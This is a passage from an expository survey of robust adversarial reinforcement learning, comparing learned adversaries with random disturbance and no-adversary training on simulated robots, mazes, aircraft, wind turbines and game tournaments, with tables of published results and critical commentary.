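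A frozen adversary chooses its moves in a fixed way, so in step 2 the protagonist faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as it does against a random adversary. With a learned adversary, however, that process changes each time step 2 is repeated. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. TRPO learns only from fresh episodes, so the protagonist never learns from data about an outdated adversary.

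Training the adversary also takes simulator time. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that alternating training effectively doubles the number of samples needed. They studied adversaries that falsify observations, and avoided the extra samples by deriving the adversary's moves from the protagonist's value estimate. In a zero-sum game, a position worth 7 to the protagonist is worth −7 to the adversary, so a second learner is unnecessary. In RARL, the no-adversary baseline can match the protagonist's number of practice episodes or the total simulator time, but not both.

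### What the 2017 experiments found

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone. On the clean test, the RARL policies had a higher average return in all four of the harder tasks. The table compares the best policy from each group, with standard deviations.

| Task | No adversary | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
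| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

On the clean test, the half-cheetah and the walker gained 7 and 8 per cent, while the swimmer and the hopper lost about 1 per cent. These gains mean that RARL helped the learning itself. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary training runs on tasks like the walker produce a stable gait. RARL also made results more consistent from run to run, most visibly on the hopper.

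"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) then tested the policies without an adversary, changing the mass of the robot's torso or the friction of the floor. The RARL policies kept more of their return than the baseline, whose performance fell sharply when the friction changed. They also did better than the baseline against a new adversary trained to defeat each finished policy.

All these comparisons are with training without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues warned that a protagonist could overfit to an adversary that never changes, so they preferred a learned adversary to a random or fixed one. They did not train against a random or fixed adversary, so their results show that a learned adversary is better than none, but not whether it is better than random pushes.

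### Smaller gains in later repetitions

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, repeated the comparison on three of the robots with the same learning method and ten random seeds. They also tested a "herd" of several adversaries, training the protagonist against the few that currently reduce its return most. The scores are normalised returns. In the random test, noise disturbed the robot's actions.

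| Robot and test | No adversary | RARL | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, clean | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, random | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hopper, worst-case | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah, clean | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Half-cheetah, worst-case | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Walker, clean | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Walker, random | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
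| Walker, worst-case | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

RARL clearly beat the baseline only on the hopper's random and worst-case tests. The half-cheetah improved more under random noise, but the baseline's score there varied by 0.2. Dong and colleagues write that adversarial training also improved clean performance, which is true of the herd on two robots but not of RARL.

Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2023), in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found even less benefit from RARL. They trained 40 agents per method and kept the best 20. In the RARL group, three adversaries took turns disturbing the protagonist's actions. Scores in the unmodified environments were comparable. Across 64 combinations of altered mass and friction, the half-cheetah averaged 902 without an adversary and 914 with RARL, while the hopper averaged 673 without an adversary and 645 with RARL.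 Discarding the worst half of the agents may have hidden one of the benefits in the 2017 results, that fewer training runs went badly.

Casper and colleagues also let the adversaries see the protagonist's chosen action and some of its network's internal activity. The averages then rose to 1,019 and 716. There was only weak evidence that this beat training alone, with p-values of 0.085 and 0.095.

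### Learned adversaries against random disturbance

Several benchmarks compare RARL with domain randomisation. In *RRLS* (2024), a set of robot tasks with ten seeds per method, RARL scored higher than an ordinary learner in the worst case but lower on average in most tasks. Domain randomisation had better worst-case scores than RARL on every robot except the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. *RRLS* measured the worst case under the least favourable physical settings, not against a newly trained adversary.

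The gap is wider in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024). On one task with Ant, a four-legged robot, the worst-case score was 1.64 for domain randomisation and −1.77 for RARL. On one hopper task, the scores were 4.68 and 3.34. However, RARL used an older learning algorithm, DDPG, while domain randomisation used its improved successor, TD3. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) has the same mismatch, and attributes RARL's weakness to the instability of two players learning at once. Because the algorithms differ in both papers, we cannot tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from the adversary.

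The aircraft experiment in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* avoids this problem. A simulated model aircraft with a wingspan of about two metres had to follow looping paths in gusty wind. During training, either random changes or a learned adversary disturbed six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine the forces and turning moments on the aircraft. Both kinds of disturbance had the same limits on size and rate of change. Each row of the table covers four trained policies, each tested in 1,000 flights against a learned adversary.

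| Training disturbance | Iterations | Average error | Largest error per flight, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Learned adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Learned adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 100 iterations, the policies trained against the learned adversary were the worst of all, probably because they had not yet converged. After 500, each of the four had a smaller typical largest error than any of the eight randomly trained policies. The learned adversary had used as many simulator steps as the protagonist. Giving those steps to random training would probably not have closed the gap, since accuracy under random training did not improve between 100 and 500 iterations. (The randomly trained aircraft did learn to use their controls more sparingly.)

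The comparison included neither a policy trained without aerodynamic disturbance nor a test without it. It therefore shows that learned disturbance worked better than random disturbance in long training, but not whether random disturbance helped or hurt compared with none. The test adversary had been trained against a separate, conventional controller, so the test did not favor any of the policies, but the adversary was not trained to find their particular weaknesses.

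The newest benchmark gives little reason to expect one method to perform best everywhere. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 robust methods, including RARL and domain randomisation, under 273 disturbance settings. The robust methods beat ordinary ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

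### What happens to the three sources of trouble

A learned adversary moves the objective from the average towards the worst case. The results of *RRLS* fit this, since RARL improved the worst-case score and lowered the average score, though the comparison was with no adversary. In the aircraft experiment, the learned adversary reduced the average error by 15 per cent and the largest error by 27 per cent relative to random disturbance over 500 iterations. The largest error fell more, as it should under a shift towards the worst case, but the average error also fell, so the aircraft did not simply sacrifice ordinary performance to avoid large errors.

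In principle, a learned adversary adds little noise to the returns used for training if its moves are predictable. Pinto and colleagues found that their adversaries followed recognisable patterns. When the cart under the pendulum stood still and the pole was tilted, the adversary pushed the pole further in the direction of the tilt. When the hopper was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against its motion. In an example flight, the aircraft's adversary mostly kept the coefficients at the limits of their permitted range. None of these researchers measured how much of the variance in the returns came from the adversary.

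Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement in *UACER*, where they argue that an adversary that keeps changing makes training unstable. Every five iterations, they tested the protagonist under varied physical conditions and recorded the percentage by which its score had dropped since the previous check. They averaged these drops over training, with five seeds on each of four tasks. RARL had average drops of 56, 4, 30 and 7 per cent, compared with 61, 3, 33 and 5 per cent for soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm without an adversary. These differences are all within the variation between runs, so by this measure the learned adversary did not clearly make training more or less steady.

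A central argument for RARL was that it covers failure states better. Pinto and colleagues compared RARL to hard-example mining, in which a learner practises mainly on the examples it gets wrong. Laux and colleagues measured the change in coverage directly with their maps of the maze. For adversaries that push a robot, the only evidence is final scores, because the studies did not count how often the protagonist skidded or lost its balance in training. The herd scored 0.84 on the hopper's worst-case test, compared with 0.54 for RARL, which suggests that a single adversary misses many failures, although several adversaries also needed more training than one.

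### An adversary that improves with the protagonist

A learned adversary can also provide a curriculum. Early in training, a walking robot falls whether or not anything pushes it, so the adversary's choices hardly affect the return and it learns little. Once the robot can walk, a well-timed push affects the return much more, so the adversary can learn more. Purves and colleagues' parallel-training experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't rule out others.

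The two sides do not automatically stay evenly matched, because it is often easier to knock a robot over than to walk. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, therefore controlled the adversary's skill directly. Their method, QARL, gives the adversary a temperature α and makes it choose move b in state s with probability

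ν(b|s) ∝ exp(−Q(s,b)/α),

where Q(s,b) is the protagonist's expected return after that move. At a very high temperature, every move is equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the adversary always picks the most damaging move. QARL lowers the temperature during training, but only as far as the protagonist can still earn a minimum return.

Reddi and colleagues compared several methods with SAC on 15 tasks, using ten seeds. They describe performance in the table as the return against a new adversary, although they also once call it "nominal" performance. Robustness is the return under altered physics without an adversary.

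| Training | Performance relative to SAC | Robustness relative to SAC |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force limit rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit rises with the protagonist's return | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Both methods that gradually raised the force limit performed worse than RARL, so increasing the difficulty gradually was not enough by itself. Making the adversary more skilful, as QARL does, worked much better. Some of QARL's advantage may come from its protagonist being able to observe the adversary's temperature and adapt to it.

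Wu and colleagues reran RARL and QARL on four of these tasks, using Reddi and colleagues' code and five seeds, then trained a new adversary against each finished protagonist. Their own method, UACER, adds an ensemble of five value estimates to QARL. It uses the average of the estimates plus a bonus for disagreement among them. The bonus encourages exploration and shrinks during training.

| Training | Cart-pole | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
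|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

QARL had no detectable advantage over RARL here, so the evidence for its curriculum is weaker than the first study suggested. The ensemble brought large gains on three tasks. On the cart-pole, which rewards the protagonist only when it gets the pole upright, the other two methods varied so much that some runs must have gone badly while others succeeded. (Wu and colleagues label the spreads as standard errors, but 183 is too large to be the standard error of five returns between 0 and 500, so they are probably standard deviations.)

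These gains could mean that less noisy value estimates help a protagonist cope with a learned adversary, or that ensembles help with or without one, as they did in the driving study by Pan and colleagues. Wu and colleagues did not train an ensemble without an adversary, so their results cannot separate these explanations. They also did not train a group with random disturbance or report a separate clean score, so their results cannot show whether random opposition would have been better or worse.

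### Why a nearly random start need not do lasting harm

RARL also begins with something close to random opposition. A new adversary network's outputs are usually small, so most of its first pushes come from the noise it adds to explore. If random opposition can make a policy worse, this early phase might do so too.

The early objective matters less than the later one if the protagonist keeps trying alternatives. In the yard example, the path gives a reward of 8 without a shove and 3 with one, and the detour always gives 5. Suppose a QARL adversary sees the robot's route before deciding whether to shove. At a very high temperature, it shoves half the time, and the path is the best choice, as it was against the random adversary. At a temperature of 20, it shoves a robot on the path 56 per cent of the time, and the path is still better than the detour, with an average reward of 5.2. Below a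 temperature of about 12, the path averages less than 5 and the detour becomes the best choice. A robot that still tries the detour occasionally can then switch to it.

The effect of early noise also fades. If a learner moves each value estimate a tenth of the way towards every new return, then after 50 more returns the earlier ones carry only about 0.5 per cent of the weight. Poor coverage of failure states also does less damage early in training than later. An untrained policy reaches those states without an adversary, and a robot that cannot yet walk gains little from practising recovery from a rare skid.

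A random phase can even be useful, because it lets the protagonist earn some reward before the adversary becomes strong. Pan and colleagues delayed their adversary for the same reason. QARL produced a good final policy after a deliberately random start, but Reddi and colleagues did not compare that start with an equally long phase without any adversary, so their results don't show that the random phase itself helped.

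The harm can still last if the protagonist settles on a policy too early. In the earlier gate example, a robot trained against a random opponent learned to gamble on the gate being open. If it has stopped exploring by the time the adversary learns to shut the gate, it may keep losing 10 points without trying the guarded route. Short training creates a similar risk, because it may end before the protagonist has adjusted to the stronger adversary. This might have contributed to the aircraft policies' poor results after 100 iterations, though they may simply have needed more practice.

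### Why the final test needs a new adversary

The adversary from training is a poor test of the finished protagonist. Suppose a robot can brace against pushes from the left, brace against pushes from the right, or stand square. It scores 9 if it braces against the correct side, 1 if it braces against the wrong side, and 6 if it stands square. While the frozen adversary pushes from the left, the protagonist learns to brace against the left. If training ends there, it scores 9 against that adversary. A new adversary trained against this policy will learn to push from the right, and the score will drop to 1. Standing square scores 6 against both adversaries, so it is the more robust policy, but a test against the old adversary ranks it lower.

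More training might not fix this. The adversary could switch to the right, the protagonist could follow, and the score against the latest partner could swing between 1 and 9 indefinitely. A rising score during training may therefore mean only that the protagonist has just updated.

For a fair final test, researchers should give the challenger the same training budget against every policy they compare. A single challenger may get stuck on a poor attack, so it is better to train several. Dong and colleagues trained challengers with ten different seeds for each policy.

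The no-adversary baseline also needs to be tested against new adversaries. Wu and colleagues left SAC out of this comparison because it had trained without an adversary, but a new adversary can be trained against any frozen policy. Reddi and colleagues included SAC in their comparison.

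## When a learned adversary also makes the policy worse

A learned adversary is trained to lower the protagonist's return, so it doesn't always give the protagonist the practice it most needs. The adversary can overwhelm a protagonist early in training, teach it to counter only a single strategy, make it forget earlier skills, or create impossible tasks. Researchers have found partial remedies for each problem, and several put some randomness back into training.

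### An adversary that is too strong too early

If an adversary makes every attempt fail, all actions look equally bad to the protagonist, so it has nothing to learn from. Dennis and colleagues produced this failure with the simulated hopper. The adversary twisted each joint at every time step, and the limit on its strength rose over 300 iterations from a tenth of the protagonist's strength to all of it. The protagonist's reward then fell to zero and stayed there. The finished policy also did badly when the forces and the robot's mass varied.

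The simplest remedy is a lower limit, but the designer then has to guess the right one. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, instead make large forces unprofitable. In their method, called CoDRA, the protagonist minimises a cost, and the adversary maximises the ratio of that cost to the force it spends:

J = E[Σₖ γᵏcₖ] / E[Σₖ γᵏ|wₖ|²],

where cₖ is the cost and wₖ the adversary's force at step k. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it pays only if the cost more than quadruples. An ordinary adversary would double its force to raise the cost from 10 to 12. The ratio restrains only the adversary, and the protagonist still tries to lower the cost as before. Taken literally, the formula would favour an adversary that hardly pushes at all, because it would divide whatever cost remained by almost nothing. Lee and Lee add a constant to the denominators in the training updates,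 which limits this effect.

The experiments used a cart that balances either a single pole or two poles linked end to end. Each method had twenty training runs of 100,000 steps. One group of runs used a random sideways force on the pole, drawn afresh at every step from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. The table gives average costs for the single pole, so lower is better. The last column gives the worst result across fifteen combinations of pole and cart mass, with no force applied.

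| Training | Clean test | Constant force of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

The random force more than doubled the clean cost and doubled the cost with the worst masses. The learner, the budget and the tests were the same, which suggests that random opposition did direct harm, but the gap between 1.45 and 0.61 could also be chance. Costs varied so much between runs that even the larger gap between CoDRA's 1.91 and RARL's 0.59 was not statistically significant. The random force was also stronger than the learned one. Lee and Lee limited the learned adversaries to a force of 2.5 on this task, and about 40 per cent of the random draws exceeded that limit.

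Training against the unrestrained adversary in RARL did not make the policy worse on the clean test. Policies trained against two other learned adversaries, which altered the commands to the cart's motor, had much higher clean costs of 4.24 and 8.17.

The results were very different with two poles, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty. The clean cost was 0.08 with CoDRA and 0.91 with the random force, while training without an adversary gave a cost about thirty times CoDRA's. The random force therefore helped on this harder task, but CoDRA's restrained learned adversary helped much more. Under a constant force of 4, CoDRA's cost was 2.63 and RARL's was 5.13. When the lower pole had half its usual mass and the upper pole had twice its usual mass, however, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for one of the adversaries that tampered with the motor.

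### Overfitting to one opponent

An adversary of suitable strength can still train a policy against too narrow a range of disturbances, as with the earlier example of the robot that braced only against pushes from the left. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has learned to lean into a north wind and may fall when the wind comes from the south or stops. Adding random variation to each gust does not solve this, because the gusts either still come mostly from one side or cancel out on average. Either way, the robot never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

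To check for such overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues trained several protagonist-adversary pairs from different random seeds, then swapped the adversaries. The protagonists had high returns against their own adversaries but very low returns against those from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same limits. The researchers then trained each protagonist against three adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. These protagonists also did well against adversaries from other runs.

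They also compared average returns on three simulated robots with altered mass and friction, using ten seeds per method. In the "range" tests, one friction value applied to the whole robot. In the "mixed" tests, some body parts had the highest friction in the range and others the lowest. Domain randomisation had trained its protagonists on exactly the ranges of mass and friction used in the range tests.

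| Robot and test | No adversary | Randomised | One adversary | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, range | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, mixed | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah, range | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, range | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant, mixed | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

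Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that a single adversary can make a policy less robust. These averages only weakly support this, because the largest loss was 7 per cent and the same hopper policies nearly doubled the baseline's return on the mixed tests. Three adversaries did better than one in every row, which is a stronger finding. All methods used the same total number of simulator steps, so each adversary in a larger group had less practice. On the hopper's mixed tests, returns rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then tended to decline as it increased to the maximum of eleven.

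Tang and colleagues found a clearer drawback to relying on one adversary in their chasing task. They compared robots trained against learned dots with robots trained to chase motionless ones. The motionless dots appeared at random in a cone in front of the robot, in a full ring around it, or at the corners of a random zigzag. Because these positions came from fixed distributions, the motionless dots were random adversaries. In the table, a score of 1 is the reward of the robot trained for that test.

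| Training | Cone | Ring | Zigzag | Learned dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, cone | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Random, ring | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Random, zigzag | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| One learned dot | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Varied set of dots | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The single learned dot escaped by dodging sideways, and the robot learned to counter this by running fast. It therefore never learned to turn sharply, which the ring and zigzag tests required. It did better with dots that moved, catching 51 per cent of learned dots that it had not met in training, while the randomly trained robots caught between 13 and 30 per cent. The robot trained against the varied set caught 98 per cent and scored slightly below a randomly trained robot only on the zigzag test. Tang and colleagues trained one robot per method for this comparison, so it is unclear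 how much the scores would vary between training runs.

### Forgetting earlier lessons

Replacing the adversary in each round doesn't necessarily make the protagonist more versatile, because the same neural network can lose earlier skills while it learns to counter the newest opponent. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Tang and colleagues warn that a chasing robot may learn to follow a dot that darts left and forget how to catch one that darts right.

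In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting over successive rounds. Their simulated wind farm has two turbines, one behind the other. The protagonist can turn the turbines slightly out of the wind so that the slow air behind the front turbine misses the rear one. Its reward is the percentage gain in power over leaving both turbines facing the wind. The adversary falsifies the sensor readings within set limits, such as 10 degrees for the wind direction.

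In what the researchers call an Arms Race, each protagonist trained for 250,000 steps against only the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against that protagonist. The protagonists' performance with accurate sensors generally declined over the rounds. It was lowest in round 4 and improved after round 6, but the round 9 protagonist had again largely lost the ability to work with accurate readings. The adversaries also forgot, and the later ones did less damage than the first to a conventional controller that did not learn.

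One possible remedy is to keep earlier adversaries in training. In a second method, each episode's opponent was drawn at random from a pool of all previous adversaries and random sensor noise. Protagonists trained this way had the best clean performance in nearly every round, but it also collapsed after round 8. Adding some episodes with accurate sensors might help, since the protagonist may otherwise get too little practice with true readings.

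Despite the forgetting, the Arms Race produced the most robust single controller. In its worst test it still generated 7.9 per cent more power than turbines that simply faced the wind, while a controller trained only with random noise lost 39 per cent in its worst test. However, Quick and colleagues picked the Arms Race controller because it had done best against the learned adversaries, and they warn that other training seeds would almost certainly give different results. The study shows that training against a learned adversary can produce a much more robust controller than training with random noise, but that the last policy in a training run may not be the best one to keep.

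### Environments that nobody can solve

An adversary that builds the environment can defeat the protagonist by making the task impossible. In a maze, it only has to wall off the goal. No policy can score there, so the protagonist learns nothing. Limiting the number of walls would not help much, because a few well-placed walls are enough.

PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, removes the incentive by changing what the adversary earns. It adds a second learner, called the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the difference between their returns:

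regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is the return in the maze that the adversary has built. In general, regret means the gap between what a policy achieves and the best that any policy could have achieved. Nobody knows the best possible return in a new maze, so the antagonist stands in for the ideal policy. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The adversary places the start, the goal and the obstacles.
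2. The protagonist and the antagonist each try the maze several times. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
3. All three learners update. The adversary and the antagonist try to increase the regret, and the protagonist tries to reduce it.

Some made-up returns show how this affects the adversary's choice.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
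|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A few turns | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Many turns | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would do equally well with the last two mazes. Under PAIRED, it does best with the second, since quick solutions receive more reward and the antagonist is faster in an easier maze. As the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, their regret shrinks and the adversary has to build harder ones. PAIRED's weakness is that it depends on a good antagonist, because a maze that neither learner can solve has zero regret even if a solution exists.

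Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random obstacles and with an ordinary adversary, which was rewarded when the protagonist failed. They tested the policies on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In the Labyrinth maze, protagonists trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent after training with the ordinary adversary and none after random training. In the one called Maze, PAIRED succeeded in 18 per cent and the other two methods in none. Random obstacles rarely form long corridors, so the randomly trained protagonists had little practice with them. But on an easier test with 50 scattered blocks, random training was significantly better than training with the ordinary adversary. No group trained in an empty maze, so the experiment does not show whether random obstacles or the ordinary adversary did harm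 compared with no adversary.

### Random levels with a filter

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to lay out each maze before the protagonist entered it. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, protagonists trained with this generator did much worse than those trained in random mazes. The generator was rewarded only after finishing the whole layout, which made it hard to tell which wall had mattered, and its mazes were too alike.

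The most successful methods for small mazes generate levels at random and then choose which ones to train on. As *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) explains, PLR stores random levels with high estimated regret and replays them, while its successor ACCEL also makes random changes to stored levels. These methods don't need a learned generator, but they aren't strictly random adversaries either, because the choice of levels depends on how the protagonist performs.

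Choosing levels by estimated regret does not always beat sampling them at random. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, simulated robots that used laser distance readings to reach their goals around obstacles. With four robots at once, PLR and ACCEL did no better than plain domain randomisation. To find out why, they collected 2,500 levels for a single robot and compared the regret estimates with the robot's success rates. The estimates were poor at identifying levels that the robot solved only some of the time. Many of the levels chosen for their high estimates were ones the robot had already mastered, so much of the training was wasted.

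Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimate with p(1−p), where p is the robot's success rate on a level. This score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Their method typically tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on an equal mixture of those and new random levels. With a single robot, all methods, including training on random levels alone, had similar average success on new levels, but theirs did better on the levels where each trained policy did worst.

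Filtering works only if the random generator sometimes produces useful levels. Mead and colleagues showed this by adding a key and a locked door to their mazes. In most random layouts, the protagonist can walk around the door and ignore the key. Layouts that require the key are rare, and they become harder to find as the maze grows. Mead and colleagues therefore trained a generator that builds each part of the maze only when the protagonist is about to see it. The generator gets a reward for each part, so it can learn more easily which choices made the maze difficult. On small mazes without keys, it performed about as well as the best filtering methods. On mazes with keys it did better, and its lead grew when the training mazes were 17 or 21 squares wide. However, training took about four times as long, and the researchers compared methods by the number of protagonist updates, not by time.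 With equal computing time, the generator's lead might have been smaller.

### When constant attack costs more than randomisation

Constant interference from a learned adversary can also harm a robot's policy more than random disturbance does. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a humanoid robot to walk over uneven ground. The adversary could falsify the robot's observations and alter its motor commands, and one version interfered at every step. As the researchers made that version stronger, the robot's performance without interference fell further than it did after domain randomisation. They attribute this to constant attack keeping the robot in unusual states and making it too cautious.

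The second version had to pay for each step on which it interfered:

adversary's reward = damage to the robot's stability − λ × number of attacks.

With a moderate λ, the adversary did not attack the robot on flat ground but attacked when it was about to climb stairs. If λ was too low, the adversary wasted attacks on moments when the robot was stable. If λ was too high, the adversary attacked so seldom that the robot learned little. Protagonists trained against this selective adversary lost less clean performance than those trained under constant attack.

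Zhang and colleagues also compared policies trained with no adversary, with random disturbance and with the selective adversary. When tested under random disturbance, the policies succeeded in 77.3, 94.4 and 97.4 per cent of trials respectively. Under learned attacks, they succeeded in 0, 0 and 95.7 per cent. Training with random disturbance therefore helped against random disturbance but not against learned attacks. The 95.7 per cent figure may overstate the policy's robustness, because the researchers do not say that they trained a new attacker against the finished policy.

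On a real robot, the policy trained with the selective adversary completed 90 of 100 attempts across slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, while the policy trained with domain randomisation completed 64. Some of that lead may have come from extra training, because the adversarial training started from an already trained policy.

### The choice of random range

Domain randomisation has its own weakness, since someone has to choose the range. In Vinitsky and colleagues' results, it was the best method in all four hopper and ant tests but the worst on the half-cheetah, where its return was 32 per cent below the no-adversary baseline on the range tests and 35 per cent below it on the mixed ones. This is among the strongest evidence that random variation in training can produce a worse policy than no variation.

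For the half-cheetah, the researchers multiplied the normal friction by a random factor between 0.1 and 0.9, so every training episode was more slippery than usual. The protagonist learned to do well on the most slippery floors but became much worse on the others. It had no memory apart from its previous action, so it could hardly adapt its gait to each floor. When the researchers changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

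Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the protagonist gave up returns at some friction values to gain more at others. This trade-off can explain why the policy did better at some values than at others, but not why its average return was lower than the baseline's across the range it had trained on. The learning itself must have fallen short, as in some of Bono and colleagues' noisy games. Vinitsky and colleagues also attribute the result partly to optimisation difficulties. For example, a very slippery floor may lead the learner to adopt an awkward gait early in training and never abandon it.

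Widening the range of training conditions can therefore make a policy worse. The range may include conditions so difficult that they hold back learning on the rest, and a memoryless protagonist may have to use one gait on floors that call for different ones. Learned adversaries avoided this problem in the half-cheetah experiment, but their designers still had to choose how hard the adversaries could push.

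### Which opposition suits which task

Training without an adversary is a reasonable choice when the policy will run in conditions close to the simulator's and the available disturbances are severe. On the single pole, a strong random force did not help on any of the three tests in the table. Even when robustness matters, it can help to start with some undisturbed training, as Pan and colleagues did.

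Random opposition is the better choice when random draws often produce the situations that matter and the designer knows roughly what range to expect. It also suits a small training budget because there is no second learner to train. A designer can check whether it is likely to work by running an existing policy under random disturbance and counting the failures. If one episode in 20 ends in a fall, 10,000 episodes contain about 500 falls to learn from. If falls are much rarer, random training will probably waste most of its budget.

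A learned adversary is worth the extra effort when failures are rare under random disturbance but plausible in use, or when someone may attack the system deliberately. Training needs a limit or penalty on the adversary's interference, enough time for the protagonist to adapt, and preferably several different opponents. If the adversary builds the environment, its reward must also depend on the task being solvable.

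Many tasks call for a mix of training conditions. A delivery robot spends most of its time on ordinary pavements but must also withstand an occasional shove. It could train mainly in undisturbed and randomly varied conditions, with a smaller share of episodes against a changing set of learned adversaries. The right proportions depend on how much ordinary performance the designer is willing to give up to improve worst-case performance.

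## Random opponents in competitive games and in language-model training

In chess or soccer, the opponent is part of the task, so experiments seldom have a no-adversary baseline. Researchers instead compare a random opponent with a scripted one, with self-play (training against current or past copies of the protagonist) or with a pool of earlier opponents. Littman's soccer experiment made this kind of comparison. If a protagonist plays worse after training against a random opponent, that opponent was less useful for training than the alternatives. This does not establish harm as defined earlier, because nobody knows how the same protagonist would have played after training alone.

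In the early 1990s, Epstein's *Toward an Ideal Trainer* studied which kinds of practice best teach a program to play games. Practice that repeated the same few lines of good play left the program poorly prepared for the variety it met later. Random choices added variety but did not reliably prepare the program. A program that directed its own practice could overlook important situations. Combining expert lessons with practice in which the program used its knowledge to explore further was particularly effective. Epstein recommended varied practice with play at many levels of skill.

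These results fit the coverage explanation. In a difficult game, a learner sees only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and some positions matter far more than others. An opponent that always plays the same strong opening prevents the learner from seeing positions that arise from other openings. Random moves lead to more kinds of position, but they reach the important ones only by chance. Random variety can therefore work well in one game and badly in another, and later experiments with neural networks found both outcomes.

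### A tournament in Tron

In the video game Tron, each player leaves a wall behind as it moves across a grid, and a player who hits any wall is out. *Colosseum RL* (Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues, 2019) trained nine agents to play a four-player version on a 15-by-15 grid. All nine used the same learning algorithm and network design, trained for 2.72 million time steps, and differed only in their opponents.

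Three of the agents trained against a scripted player that drives straight ahead until something blocks its path, then turns to a free side. The script had three versions, in which a random action replaced the scripted one 5, 25 or 100 per cent of the time. Two other agents trained against frozen copies of themselves, which the researchers replaced whenever the learner's win rate reached 50 or 80 per cent. The last four trained against opponents drawn from a pool of 4 or 16 recent copies, with an 80 per cent chance of drawing the latest one.

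The nine agents and the three untrained scripts then played a tournament of 25,000 games. Shmakov and colleagues ranked them with a voting method that combines the results of each pair of players.

| Place | Training opponents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Script with 5% random actions |
| 2 | Script with 25% random actions |
| 3 | Pool of 4 copies, replaced at 50% wins |
| 4 | Latest copy, replaced at 50% wins |
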